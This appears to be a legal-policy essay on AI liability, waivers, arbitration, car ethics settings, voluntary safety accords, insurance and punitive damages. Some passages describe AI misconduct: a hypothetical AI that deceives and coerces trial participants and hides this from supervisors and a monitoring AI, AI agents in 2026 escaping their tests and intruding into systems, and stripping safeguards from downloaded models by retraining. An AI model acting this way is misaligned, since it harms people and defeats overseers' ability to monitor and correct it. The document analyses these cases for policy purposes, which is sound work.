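Safeguards remain partly voluntary. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework, so it had expanded its testing of safeguards. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious misuse. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but largely lets them decide what it contains. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, the test would instead be whether an agent's safeguards were reasonable.

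The main objection to all these duties is that most people who ask about dangerous subjects have good reasons. Suppose a model receives a million questions about computer security, and 100 come from criminals. A filter that blocks 90% of those and 1% of the rest will stop 90 criminal requests and 9,999 lawful ones. If each blocked lawful request costs its user $10 in lost time, the filter costs about $1,100 for each criminal request it stops. It is worth having only if each of those criminal requests would, on average, have led to more than $1,100 of harm that the criminal couldn't have done another way.

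The filter easily passes that test for attacks on hospitals, but it is probably a waste for questions that any textbook answers. Ramakrishnan's worry that developers will refuse harmless requests for code is therefore strongest when a rule makes them liable for all misuse alike. Identity checks that let 80% of the wrongly blocked users through would lower the cost to about $220 per criminal request, plus the cost of the checks. But the checks favour people with an employer who can vouch for them over students, hobbyists and researchers in poor countries, and they require a company to keep records of who asked about what.

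Open research is harder to accommodate. Scientists who study how models work often need to download and alter them, and anyone who can do that can also remove the safeguards. Banning these downloads would hurt research, but allowing them gives criminals a way around every filter on hosted models. The filters would still delay criminals as long as the best downloadable models were weaker than the best hosted ones. In AISI's 2025 tests of hacking ability, downloadable models lagged by 6 to 10 months, and the lag was shorter in later tests. Defenders can use that time to repair the weaknesses that the newest models find, but only if they get access to those models first.

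## Users and companies that opt out of the rules

People opt out of a rule when they lawfully arrange things so that it no longer applies to them or so that nobody can easily use it against them. Swindlers and hackers, by contrast, break the law and hope to get away with it.

People can opt out of rules by contract, for example by signing away the right to sue. The owner of an AI system can opt out through the settings that control how it behaves. People can also run a downloaded model without its maker's safeguards, or let software carry out a bargain that no court would enforce. A company can move to a country with looser rules.

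Opting out is often harmless. An adult who knows that an experimental AI climbing coach may suggest routes beyond her ability can reasonably accept that risk. But if the coach tells her to clear loose rocks from a ledge, the climbers below haven't agreed to the danger. A sensible general test is that opting out is tolerable when the risk falls on the person who consents to it, but the law needs a rule nobody can waive when the risk falls on others. The test can be hard to apply because it isn't always clear who bears a risk or whether they really consented.

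### Signing rights away

A waiver is a promise not to sue. American courts often enforce the waivers that gyms and ski resorts use, at least when the company was careless but not reckless. But in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had made a patient sign on admission, because he needed treatment and couldn't bargain over the terms. The same reasoning would stop a hospital from making patients waive claims over its diagnostic software, even though the risk falls only on the person who signs. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is stricter and bars manufacturers from using contracts to limit their liability to people their products injure.

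A waiver binds only the people who agree to it. If a shop rents a delivery robot and waives all claims against the maker, a pedestrian the robot knocks down can still sue the maker. The contract might also require the shop to cover any damages the maker owes, which would leave the pedestrian's rights unchanged but give the maker less reason to be careful.

Arbitration clauses are more effective at keeping companies out of court. They send disputes to a private arbitrator, usually leave little chance of appeal, and often ban class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained about paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule against such bans on class actions.

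Suppose an AI shopping agent overcharges a million users by $30 each. A class action would put $30 million at stake. If each user must bring a separate claim and only 500 do, the company pays back $15,000. Every user still has a right to a refund, but the company has almost no reason to fix the agent. Lawyers have partly solved this problem by filing thousands of individual claims at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate separately with 5,010 couriers, at a cost of about $9.5 million in fees before any hearing. But few users with a $30 complaint will find a law firm willing to organise so many claims.

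Arbitration affects people outside the dispute. Later users don't learn about a fault that an arbitrator dealt with in private, and studies of published opinions, like Yu and Hutson's, miss the dispute. Users' consent to arbitration is also weak, since hardly anyone reads the terms. In 2022 Congress let people who complain of sexual assault or harassment reject arbitration clauses they had signed before the dispute arose. It could do the same for people injured by an AI system, who could still choose arbitration once a dispute arose.

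### Cars with a selfish setting

Some drivers can already choose how aggressively their car's software drives. In October 2025 Tesla introduced a speed profile called "Mad Max" for its driver assistance system. According to release notes quoted by Electrek, it has higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than the "Hurry" profile. Some drivers reported that it could exceed the speed limit. The American road-safety regulator asked Tesla for information, and Claims Journal (2025) reports the regulator's position that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Under that position, a driver can't use the setting to opt out of a speed limit. But the position depends on there being a driver, and a car that drives itself may have only passengers.

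Philosophers have mostly discussed a more extreme choice, an "ethics setting" that determines whom a self-driving car protects when it can't avoid hurting someone. A selfish setting protects the people in the car, even if more people outside it die. An impartial setting minimises the total harm. Bracanović explains in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* that the ethicists Gogoll and Müller think letting owners choose would create a prisoner's dilemma. They want the government to require the impartial setting in every car.

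The following invented figures show an owner's yearly risk of death, in chances per 100,000, when there are only two cars on the road.

| | Other car is impartial | Other car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner's car is impartial** | 2 | 4 |
| **Owner's car is selfish** | 1 | 3 |

The selfish setting cuts an owner's risk from 2 to 1 if the other car is impartial, and from 4 to 3 if the other car is selfish. That setting is therefore best for each owner whatever the other chooses, but when both choose it, each faces a risk of 3 instead of 2. Every switch to it lowers the owner's risk by 1 and raises the other owner's by 2. Gogoll and Müller expect even well-meaning owners to switch once they realise that selfish ones are taking advantage of them.

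*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) cites survey research from 2015 in which people approved of self-driving cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Most also seemed to oppose a law requiring the impartial setting, which gives passengers no priority. If manufacturers chose the setting instead of users, competition for buyers would push them towards protecting passengers.

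Contissa and colleagues examine a car with a knob that the passenger can turn to altruistic, impartial or egoistic. They defend the idea partly on legal grounds. A human driver who kills a pedestrian because swerving would have killed the driver may have a defence of necessity. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance isn't in danger, so courts might not accept that defence from her. With the knob, the passenger makes the choice, and his own life is at stake. He might then escape punishment but still owe compensation, and his insurer would presumably charge more for the egoistic setting.

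Higher insurance premiums could discourage owners from choosing the selfish setting. If avoiding a risk of 1 in 100,000 is worth $100 a year, the selfish setting gives its owner $100 of safety and puts $200 of risk on the other owner. A $200 surcharge would persuade most people to choose the impartial setting. But rich owners might readily pay it, and the money would not protect the people near their cars.

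In real crashes, nobody knows for certain who will die, so Contissa and colleagues also consider a knob that turns continuously. By their calculation, if the passenger values his own life at k times a pedestrian's, the car protects him whenever k times his risk of death is greater than the pedestrian's risk. Suppose k is 1.5 and swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger. The car swerves if staying on course has more than a 75% chance of killing the pedestrian. If the chance is 70%, it stays on course, although an impartial car would swerve. With k at 99, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 2% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues think each legal system would have to set a limit on acceptable selfishness, and that a manufacturer whose knob went past the limit would be liable as well as the passenger.

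One objection is that cars will hardly ever face such a choice. A car that sees a pedestrian in time can brake, and a car that doesn't is unlikely to know who would survive a swerve. This is a good reason not to design traffic law around dramatic crashes, but ordinary driving involves a similar choice. A car passing a cyclist while a lorry approaches can leave more room on one side only by leaving less on the other. Moving 20 centimetres away from the lorry shifts a small risk from the passenger to the cyclist, and a large fleet would do this many thousands of times a day.

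Another objection is that a mandatory setting overrides people's consciences. Bracanović quotes a German government ethics commission, which thought that the state would be acting "in a very paternalistic manner" by prescribing the correct choice in matters of life and death. This is a persuasive objection to forcing a passenger to die for strangers, but a poor defence of the selfish setting, because the pedestrian also has a conscience and had no say in the setting. Bracanović would give cars no rules for choosing one life over another, but such a car would still have to do something, and even "brake and stay in the lane" favours people outside the lane. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving forbids cars to weigh lives by personal characteristics such as age, but Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, still calls its treatment of moral dilemmas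 "(non-)regulation".

Requiring self-driving cars to be impartial could also lead to more deaths by putting people off buying them. Suppose human-driven cars carry a risk of 10, self-driving cars with the selfish setting carry a risk of 3, and 90% of people would switch to the selfish cars. The average risk would then be 3.7 (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10). If all self-driving cars had to be impartial, the average would be lower only if at least 79% of people still switched. This calculation ignores how the different kinds of car affect each other, but it shows that the case for a mandate depends on how buyers react.

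*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* proposes a hybrid in which the law requires certain default settings. Defaults work well when people don't care enough to change them, but every car owner has a reason to change these. It would be better to let owners choose any k up to a legal limit. An owner who sets k below 1 takes on extra risk to protect strangers, which the general test allows if everyone in the car agrees. Setting k above 1 puts the extra risk on people who can't change the setting, so owners shouldn't be able to waive the limit.

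### Removed safeguards and self-executing code

People can often remove a downloaded model's safeguards with cheap retraining. Criminal law still applies to crimes committed with the altered model, but it is less clear whether removing the safeguards is itself unlawful, or who is liable if the model causes an accident.

Removing a model's safeguards is lawful in most cases. Some developers' licences forbid dangerous uses, but a licence is an agreement between the developer and the user, so a victim usually can't enforce it. Other licences have no such terms. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and someone who alters a model can become a provider. But the European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this generally happens only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, and removing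 safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

Older cases about altered machines are more helpful on liability. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker was injured. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the machine's design. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder with its guard removed, the same court held that a manufacturer might still be liable for failing to warn people about the danger of using an altered machine. By analogy, the person who removed a model's safeguards would be the main defendant, and the removal would be strong evidence of carelessness. The developer would have a good defence to a claim about the original design. A warning would achieve little, because people who remove safeguards generally know the risks.

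A researcher who removes a model's safeguards and studies it on a computer without an internet connection puts almost nobody else at risk, so the law can leave her alone. If she connects it to the internet as an agent, she puts strangers at risk. The law should therefore require anyone who connects or deploys an altered model to provide equivalent safeguards, whatever the licence allows. Criminals would ignore that duty, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so for the most dangerous models, a rule would have to bind the developer before release.

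Software can also help people avoid courts. A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically, usually on a blockchain, which is a shared record that no single participant can alter. DiMatteo discusses Lawrence Lessig's argument that "code is law", meaning that programmers in effect make rules when they decide what their software allows, and replies that this may be true in practice but doesn't make those rules legal. An illegal term remains illegal when a blockchain enforces it, although the people it harms may have little recourse.

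A smart contract can shift the burden of going to court from the lender to the borrower. Suppose the law caps interest at 36%, and an AI agent lends someone $1,000 at 300%, with her digital currency as security. Under a paper contract, the lender would have to ask a court for the excess interest, and the court would refuse. A smart contract takes the currency automatically, so the borrower has to find the lender and sue to get it back. The interest rate is illegal in both cases, but the software makes the law harder to enforce. Requiring an identifiable operator who can return the money would do more for borrowers than declaring the rate illegal again.

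*Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) predicts that AI agents that run on blockchains and control their own money could become "a-legal", or neither legal nor illegal, because legal concepts such as personhood and intention don't apply to them. Even then, the law could still apply to the people who launch, fund or profit from these agents. Something similar happened with Tornado Cash, a blockchain program that people used to hide where their digital money came from. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that the US Treasury could not sanction the program's unalterable code, because nobody could own it. The following year, a jury convicted one of its developers of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Veitch's prediction is more convincing for an agent whose makers nobody can identify.

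### Moving to a lenient country

Veitch also cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who observes that large companies can easily move across borders while many small, poorly funded agencies share the work of enforcing the law. A company can escape a rule that applies where it trains its models by training them elsewhere, but if the rule applies where people use the models, the company can escape it only by giving up those customers.

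The AI Act covers companies that offer AI systems in the European Union, wherever they are based, and some foreign systems whose output people use there. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. A company that earns $2 billion in Europe will pay it, while one that earns $10 million will leave. Leaving is usually a tolerable way to opt out, because the people the rule protected no longer face the risk. They may lose a useful product, though, and legislators should consider that loss.

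Moving abroad is a bigger problem when the harm still crosses the border. The American company Clearview AI built a facial recognition database from pictures it found online. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million for collecting images of Dutch people's faces. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the European Union and that the decision was unenforceable. The people in the database hadn't chosen to deal with Clearview, so they can't have consented to the laws of the place it operates from. The Netherlands already has the rule it needs but lacks a way to collect the fine. Requiring companies to keep a local representative and insurance would help with those that want European customers, but countries would have to agree to enforce each other's decisions to catch the others.

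### Promises that a company can leave

A company can stop complying with a voluntary commitment without relocating. The Biden administration relied on such commitments for AI safety. Fifteen leading AI companies made them in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024, according to the White House (2024).

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. Duball describes its main terms in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to stop the models hacking into systems. They also promised outside audits and an independent board committee to review progress. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign.

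Trump called the accord "morally binding". The one-page document states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors, he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

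The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, and Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| What each company has promised | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that watches over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
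| A public schedule for introducing technical controls | December 2026 |
| Basic company standards that the controls must meet | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (an aim only) | January 2027 |

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could hire one on time and then give it little access. The statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "aim" to hold the board meeting, so a company that tried and failed would have kept its word.

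Existing law could still punish some breaches. Suppose a signatory advertises that an outside auditor monitors its models but has not hired one. The FTC can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them, and this claim probably qualifies. State attorneys general have similar powers. If the company is publicly traded and knowingly told investors the same thing, those investors might sue it for securities fraud.

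Deception law is much weaker if the company merely misses a deadline. A broken promise isn't deceptive if the company meant to keep it when it made it, unless the company keeps advertising it after abandoning it. A signatory that openly leaves the accord isn't deceiving anyone either. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It gets an order first and can seek penalties if the company breaks it, as when Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order.

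Procurement would give the government more power over companies that want its business. A federal agency could make an outside audit a condition of buying a model. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly and falsely claimed to meet an important condition to get paid could then owe three times the government's loss. The company could still opt out, but it would lose the contract. An audit condition would do little about a company that sells only to the public, and the government has to write it into its contracts first.

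The accord might have its greatest legal effect in negligence cases, including those against companies that never signed it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the court thought a careful one would have. If six leading AI companies agree that outside audits are a sensible precaution, someone harmed by an unaudited model has good evidence of what reasonable care requires, though she must still prove that an audit would have prevented her loss.

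California's SB 53 is harder to opt out of, because the state can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that violates its own published safety framework. If a signatory put its promise of an outside audit into its framework, the state could enforce that promise, at least until the signatory changed the framework. Duball reports that plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face attack have already cited the state's transparency law to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously.

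The accord's promises about hacking mainly protect outsiders, such as the organisations whose systems AI agents entered in 2026. Those organisations hadn't agreed to take part in a test, so under the general test their protection shouldn't depend on a company's continued goodwill. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. A binding version should cover non-signatories that develop similar models, give auditors a right of access and set a date for their findings. It would also help signatories that intend to keep their promises, because a company that delays a release for a thorough audit is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't, much like the owner of the only impartial car.

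## Harms too large or too widely spread for lawsuits to deter

Even when people have a valid claim against a company and haven't signed it away, the company may have little reason to be careful. A company can lose only what it owns, so being liable for twenty times that amount deters it no more than being liable for just enough to bankrupt it. And if it takes $2 from each of 10 million people, the threat of lawsuits may not deter it at all, because none of those people will go to court over $2.

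Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between relying on lawsuits and regulating in advance depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. He thought governments had mostly chosen sensibly by leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

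These conditions do not all favour the same approach to AI developers. A developer usually knows more about its model than any official does. This favours liability, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to use what it knows. But a government may know things the developer does not, such as which pathogens terrorists have tried to make or what went wrong at a rival company.

Those responsible can usually pay for a crashed car or a spoiled cold store but may not be able to pay for a disaster, which favours liability for the smaller harms and regulation for the disaster. Liability is also weaker where victims are unlikely to sue. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give the example of criminals who use an AI system to help steal a woman's bank login. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system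 it was.

The cost of running each system is the hardest to judge. Courts cost little until somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to inspect companies that will never hurt anyone. But lawsuits are expensive once they start. The 2008 version of Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* cites estimates that legal and other costs come to at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives. Inspecting the few companies that build the most capable models would be cheap by comparison, but inspecting every business that uses those models would be expensive.

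### When the loss is bigger than the company

No court can make a company pay more than it has. If a disaster has probability p in a given year and would cause harm H, the expected harm is p × H, but a company with assets A has an expected liability of only p × min(H, A).

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the expected liability is only $50 million, because the developer can't pay more than it owns. A precaution that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. But it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $25 million a year, so a company that cares just about money would decline it.

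That calculation assumes strict liability. A negligence rule that worked perfectly would do somewhat better, because a company that took the precaution would escape liability and save the full $50 million. Shavell's longer survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), shows that negligence can still produce proper care when a company's assets fall somewhat short of the harm. In this example, the company would need assets of at least $200 billion, compared with $400 billion under strict liability.

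| Company's assets | Saving from the $200 million precaution under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does the company take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $25 million | $50 million | No |
| $250 billion | $125 million | $250 million | Only under negligence |
| $500 billion | $250 million | $500 million | Yes |

The largest technology companies are worth enough to be in the bottom row, but only the assets a court can reach count. A company worth $500 billion could put its riskiest project in a subsidiary with $5 billion, and courts rarely make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. Lawsuits can also fail or never be filed. The full formula in Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) includes the chance, q, that victims sue, which makes the expected liability p × q × min(H, A). If q is 50%, the first company's expected liability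 falls to $25 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability because it would be enormous.

Nobody knows how likely a $1 trillion disaster is, but whatever the chance, the threat of lawsuits makes a company with $50 billion take account of only 5% of the harm. We can therefore check for this problem before any disaster happens by comparing plausible losses with the assets and insurance available to pay for them. Most people who run AI companies surely don't want to cause a disaster, whatever it would cost them, and this may be the main thing protecting us. That is a reason to trust them, but it doesn't show that lawsuits deter them, and it weakens when a rival is about to release a similar model.

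*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (Kovač, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI that develops in ways its designers did not intend. The people and companies behind it might be unable to pay for the harm it causes, so tort law would neither deter them nor compensate the victims. The paper concludes that the debate about controlling such hazards comes down to efficient safety regulation in advance, and it opposes making the AI itself a legal person. The diagnosis is right, but a regulator can't write a specific rule against a hazard that nobody has thought of. The argument therefore supports general duties, such as testing, containment and a working way to shut a system down, better than detailed rules about what a model may do.

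Besides regulation, Shavell considers making a richer party liable for harm caused by one that can't pay, as when a lender is liable for a borrower's pollution. Many AI developers depend on much larger companies for money and computing power. If a cloud provider worth $500 billion shared a developer's liability, it would have good reason to insist on the $200 million precaution. But every supplier would then have to investigate its customers, and victims would sue more companies.

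A tax on expected harm would also work in theory. The developer in the example can't pay for a $1 trillion disaster but can easily pay $1 billion a year. If the precaution halved its tax bill, the developer would save $500 million in tax by spending $200 million. But the government would have to know p, the probability of the disaster. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks this makes a tax much harder to apply to AI than to carbon emissions, because we have a fair idea how much a ton of carbon dioxide adds to climate risk but not how much a particular training run adds to AI risk.

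### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil agrees that existing tort law can't deal with the largest risks. According to the abstract of Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so bad that compensation would not be feasible. Some of them might leave no working courts. But Weil thinks changing the law of punitive damages could solve much of the problem, by making companies pay for risking a disaster when a smaller accident reveals that they did.

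Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and a second AI system that monitors it. The drug badly injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, so they would ordinarily receive $10 million in total. Suppose the jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That risk amounts to $2 billion of expected harm, so the participants would also receive $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million each.

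American law would not allow this today. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, which Weil admits victims could seldom prove. The award is also 200 times the compensation, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. State courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but they can't overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution. Weil points out that some precedents support high multiples.

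The proposal also depends on small accidents coming first. Weil's $2 billion award makes a developer bear the full risk only if a revealing accident is certain to happen. In the earlier example, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the chance of a revealing accident is 5% a year, the award has to be $20 billion, which the company can just about pay. If the chance is 1%, the award has to be $100 billion, which the company can't pay in full because it is twice what the company owns.

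A company could also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. For example, it might buy a $20 million filter that stops its model from making minor, visible mistakes but does nothing to prevent the disaster. If it faced the $20 billion award, the filter would save it $1 billion a year, making it a far better purchase than the $200 million precaution. The public would be no safer, and might be worse off without the warning that small accidents provide. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* on the LessWrong forum, Weil accepts that this could happen. He proposes making the award depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one. This is the correct adjustment, but a jury would have to estimate something that AI researchers can't yet estimate.

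Economic theory gives this worry some support. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, model a company that sells a partly autonomous product, such as a self-driving car. The company decides how much control to give the AI and how much to spend on safety research. The AI can cause ordinary accidents and very large ones for which full liability is impractical. In the model, making the company pay more than the harm caused by ordinary accidents can stop it from giving the AI too much control, which can be worthwhile even if it reduces safety research.

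Whether this rule works depends on the kind of research the company does. If the research reduces the AI's risks in general, a well-designed liability rule produces the right balance. If the company can target the extreme risk separately, no liability rule is fully efficient, presumably because the company targets the harms it will have to pay for. The version that Chen and Hua published in *The Economic Journal* adds that regulations limiting the extreme risk can then work better than liability. This result is about a model rather than real companies, but it raises the answerable question of whether the work that prevents everyday failures also prevents catastrophic ones.

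The intrusions of 2026, in which AI agents escaped their tests and did limited damage, look like the warnings Weil has in mind. But victims need a successful claim to get punitive damages, and organisations that only had to pay for an investigation may not have one. A legislature that adopted Weil's proposal would therefore need to let victims of such near misses sue, or let a public authority sue on their behalf.

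### Insurers and the largest losses

Insurance can pay for harm that a company can't afford to cover itself, but a company that couldn't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one. As Shavell explains, someone with $10,000 who buys $100,000 of coverage is paying mostly for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. The same would be true of a developer with $50 billion that bought $1 trillion of coverage.

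Governments can make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers. Weil proposes requiring more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover the developer or investors put up enough capital instead. The other two parts of Weil's framework are strict liability and punitive damages, according to a Harvard event notice from February 2026. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), which Weil wrote with several colleagues, adds that insurance can spread the costs of AI more fairly between those who gain from it and those who lose.

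Compulsory insurance improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful its customer is and charge accordingly. Shavell warns that otherwise the customer becomes less careful, because the insurer now pays. Car insurers can learn from records of millions of crashes, but an insurer of frontier models has no record of catastrophes and would have to rely on tests, many of them run by the developer.

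Insurers are also wary of losses that happen at the same time. Suppose 10,000 warehouses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million of stock. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never get more than 140. Suppose instead that all the warehouses use the same AI agent, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update ruins the stock in every one of them on the same night. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the actual loss is zero in most years and $10 billion in about one year in 100. An insurer with $2 billion of capital can't sell that coverage, even at a fair price.

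This helps to explain why some insurers have started to exclude AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI claims from general business liability policies by using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the industry. W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion, for any actual or alleged use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professional firms. AIG also asked regulators to approve AI exclusions in 2025, but said it had no plans to use them. Other insurers see a market for AI coverage. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty chatbots in 2025.

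The exclusions matter most for small companies. If the refrigerated warehouse's policy excludes AI, the business may no longer be able to pay damages for the spoiled vaccines. If it buys separate AI cover, the insurer may ask about temperature limits and alarms, which would do more for safety than a general policy that never mentioned them. Data on how many businesses have bought such cover, and how many are uninsured without realising it, would be useful.

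In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue sensibly limits the proposal to physical injuries from AI systems such as self-driving cars and medical AI. Manufacturers and deployers would pay for all such injuries, regardless of fault, partly because the injuries mostly happen independently and are therefore insurable. Harms from a single model that thousands of companies use for the same task are less likely to be independent and insurable.

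Insurance capacity falls well short of $1 trillion. Insurers worldwide paid about $140 billion for natural disasters in 2024, an expensive year. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argues for strict liability on the ground that a single failure of a leading model could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer can absorb. But if nobody can absorb the loss, strict liability will not make the developer take account of all of it, so the argument supports regulation better than it supports strict liability.

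The nuclear industry already has an arrangement for losses too large for any company to cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American operators must buy a fixed amount of insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the operators' liability is capped at that amount. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as its precedent for AI. It proposes placing more of the liability on developers than on the businesses that use their models, because those businesses can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous.

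Weil rejects the comparison. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so capping its liability does little damage to safety, whereas nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. A cap would give AI developers less reason to prevent the worst outcomes, because others would bear the losses above it. This is a fair criticism, although bankruptcy already acts as a cap for a company with far less than $1 trillion. The shared pool is more attractive, because companies that have to pay for each other's accidents have a reason to watch each other.

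### Small losses to millions of people

A harm may also go unchallenged in court because it is small for each victim. Suppose an AI shopping assistant steers 40 million people towards slightly worse deals, costing each of them $5 a year. The total is $200 million, and the company could have prevented it for $2 million. But going to court costs far more than $5, so nobody sues, and the company's expected liability is zero. Shavell describes the same problem with a precaution that costs a hundredth of the harm. If people could sue cheaply, the threat of lawsuits would lead the company to take the precaution, and nobody would need to sue.

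Class actions are meant to deal with widely spread harms, but American federal courts still require each class member to have suffered a concrete injury to recover damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency's software compared people's names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers and wrongly flagged 8,185 class members as possible matches. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business could recover damages for this error. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen the false label in their files. A similar rule would exclude most people whom an AI system misjudges without immediate consequences.

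Fixed damages can help where the loss is real but hard to measure. The Illinois law on biometric data lets people claim at least $1,000 for a careless violation without proving how much they lost. This is why Facebook agreed to pay $650 million over its face-tagging feature. But at $1,000 per person, a minor mistake that affects a few million users can bankrupt a company.

Some harms fall on institutions and only indirectly on people. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal rules on internet providers and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had generated with simple software. The commission lost a reliable way to learn what people thought, and people who wrote honest comments lost some of their influence. None of them had a loss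 that a court could easily value in money. The attorney general obtained $4.4 million from three marketing companies, mainly because they had used real people's names without permission.

Today's language models could make the same flood of comments much harder to detect, since every comment can be different and none needs to use a real person's name. Scientific journals, courts and employers have a similar problem with fabricated papers, filings and applications. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect tort law to work poorly against election interference and damage to the information environment. Weil agrees, although he otherwise wants tort law at the centre of AI governance.

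Weil gives another example, in which no amount of money would help because the chain of causes is too long. Suppose Meta releases a model for download, and Chinese laboratories learn enough from it to catch up with OpenAI. Under pressure, OpenAI rushes out a system that injures people. A court might hold OpenAI liable, but it could not plausibly do the same to Meta, even if Meta's release made the accident more likely. Weil thinks direct regulation of downloadable models may be justified for this reason.

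Public enforcement suits these harms better than private lawsuits because an attorney general or regulator can act without having suffered a loss. An agency can stop a company from submitting fake comments or hiding its software's error rate, but in the United States it can't punish people for lawful political speech just because a machine helped them write a lot of it. Agencies also need evidence, and companies hold most of it. Requiring companies to give researchers and officials access to usage records would probably help more than a new prohibition.

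### Regulating the technology or its uses

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count almost 150 AI bills that American states enacted in 2025. They complain that the media call all of these "AI legislation", although the bills address problems as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI systems. The label hides an important choice between regulating a particular use of AI, such as hiring, and regulating the models themselves.

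The American law professors Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that governments should regulate AI as a technology instead of relying on separate rules for its applications. A model that can break into computers has that ability whether a bank, a school or a hospital is using it. Banking, education and health regulators would each see only their own part of the risk, and each might reasonably assume that another agency was dealing with the rest.

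The 2026 intrusions are good evidence for this view. They happened while developers and their partners were testing models, before any customer had used the models for a particular purpose. Rules for medical devices or for software used in hiring would not have applied. Such rules also would not cover a stolen model, or one that a company uses only for its own research.

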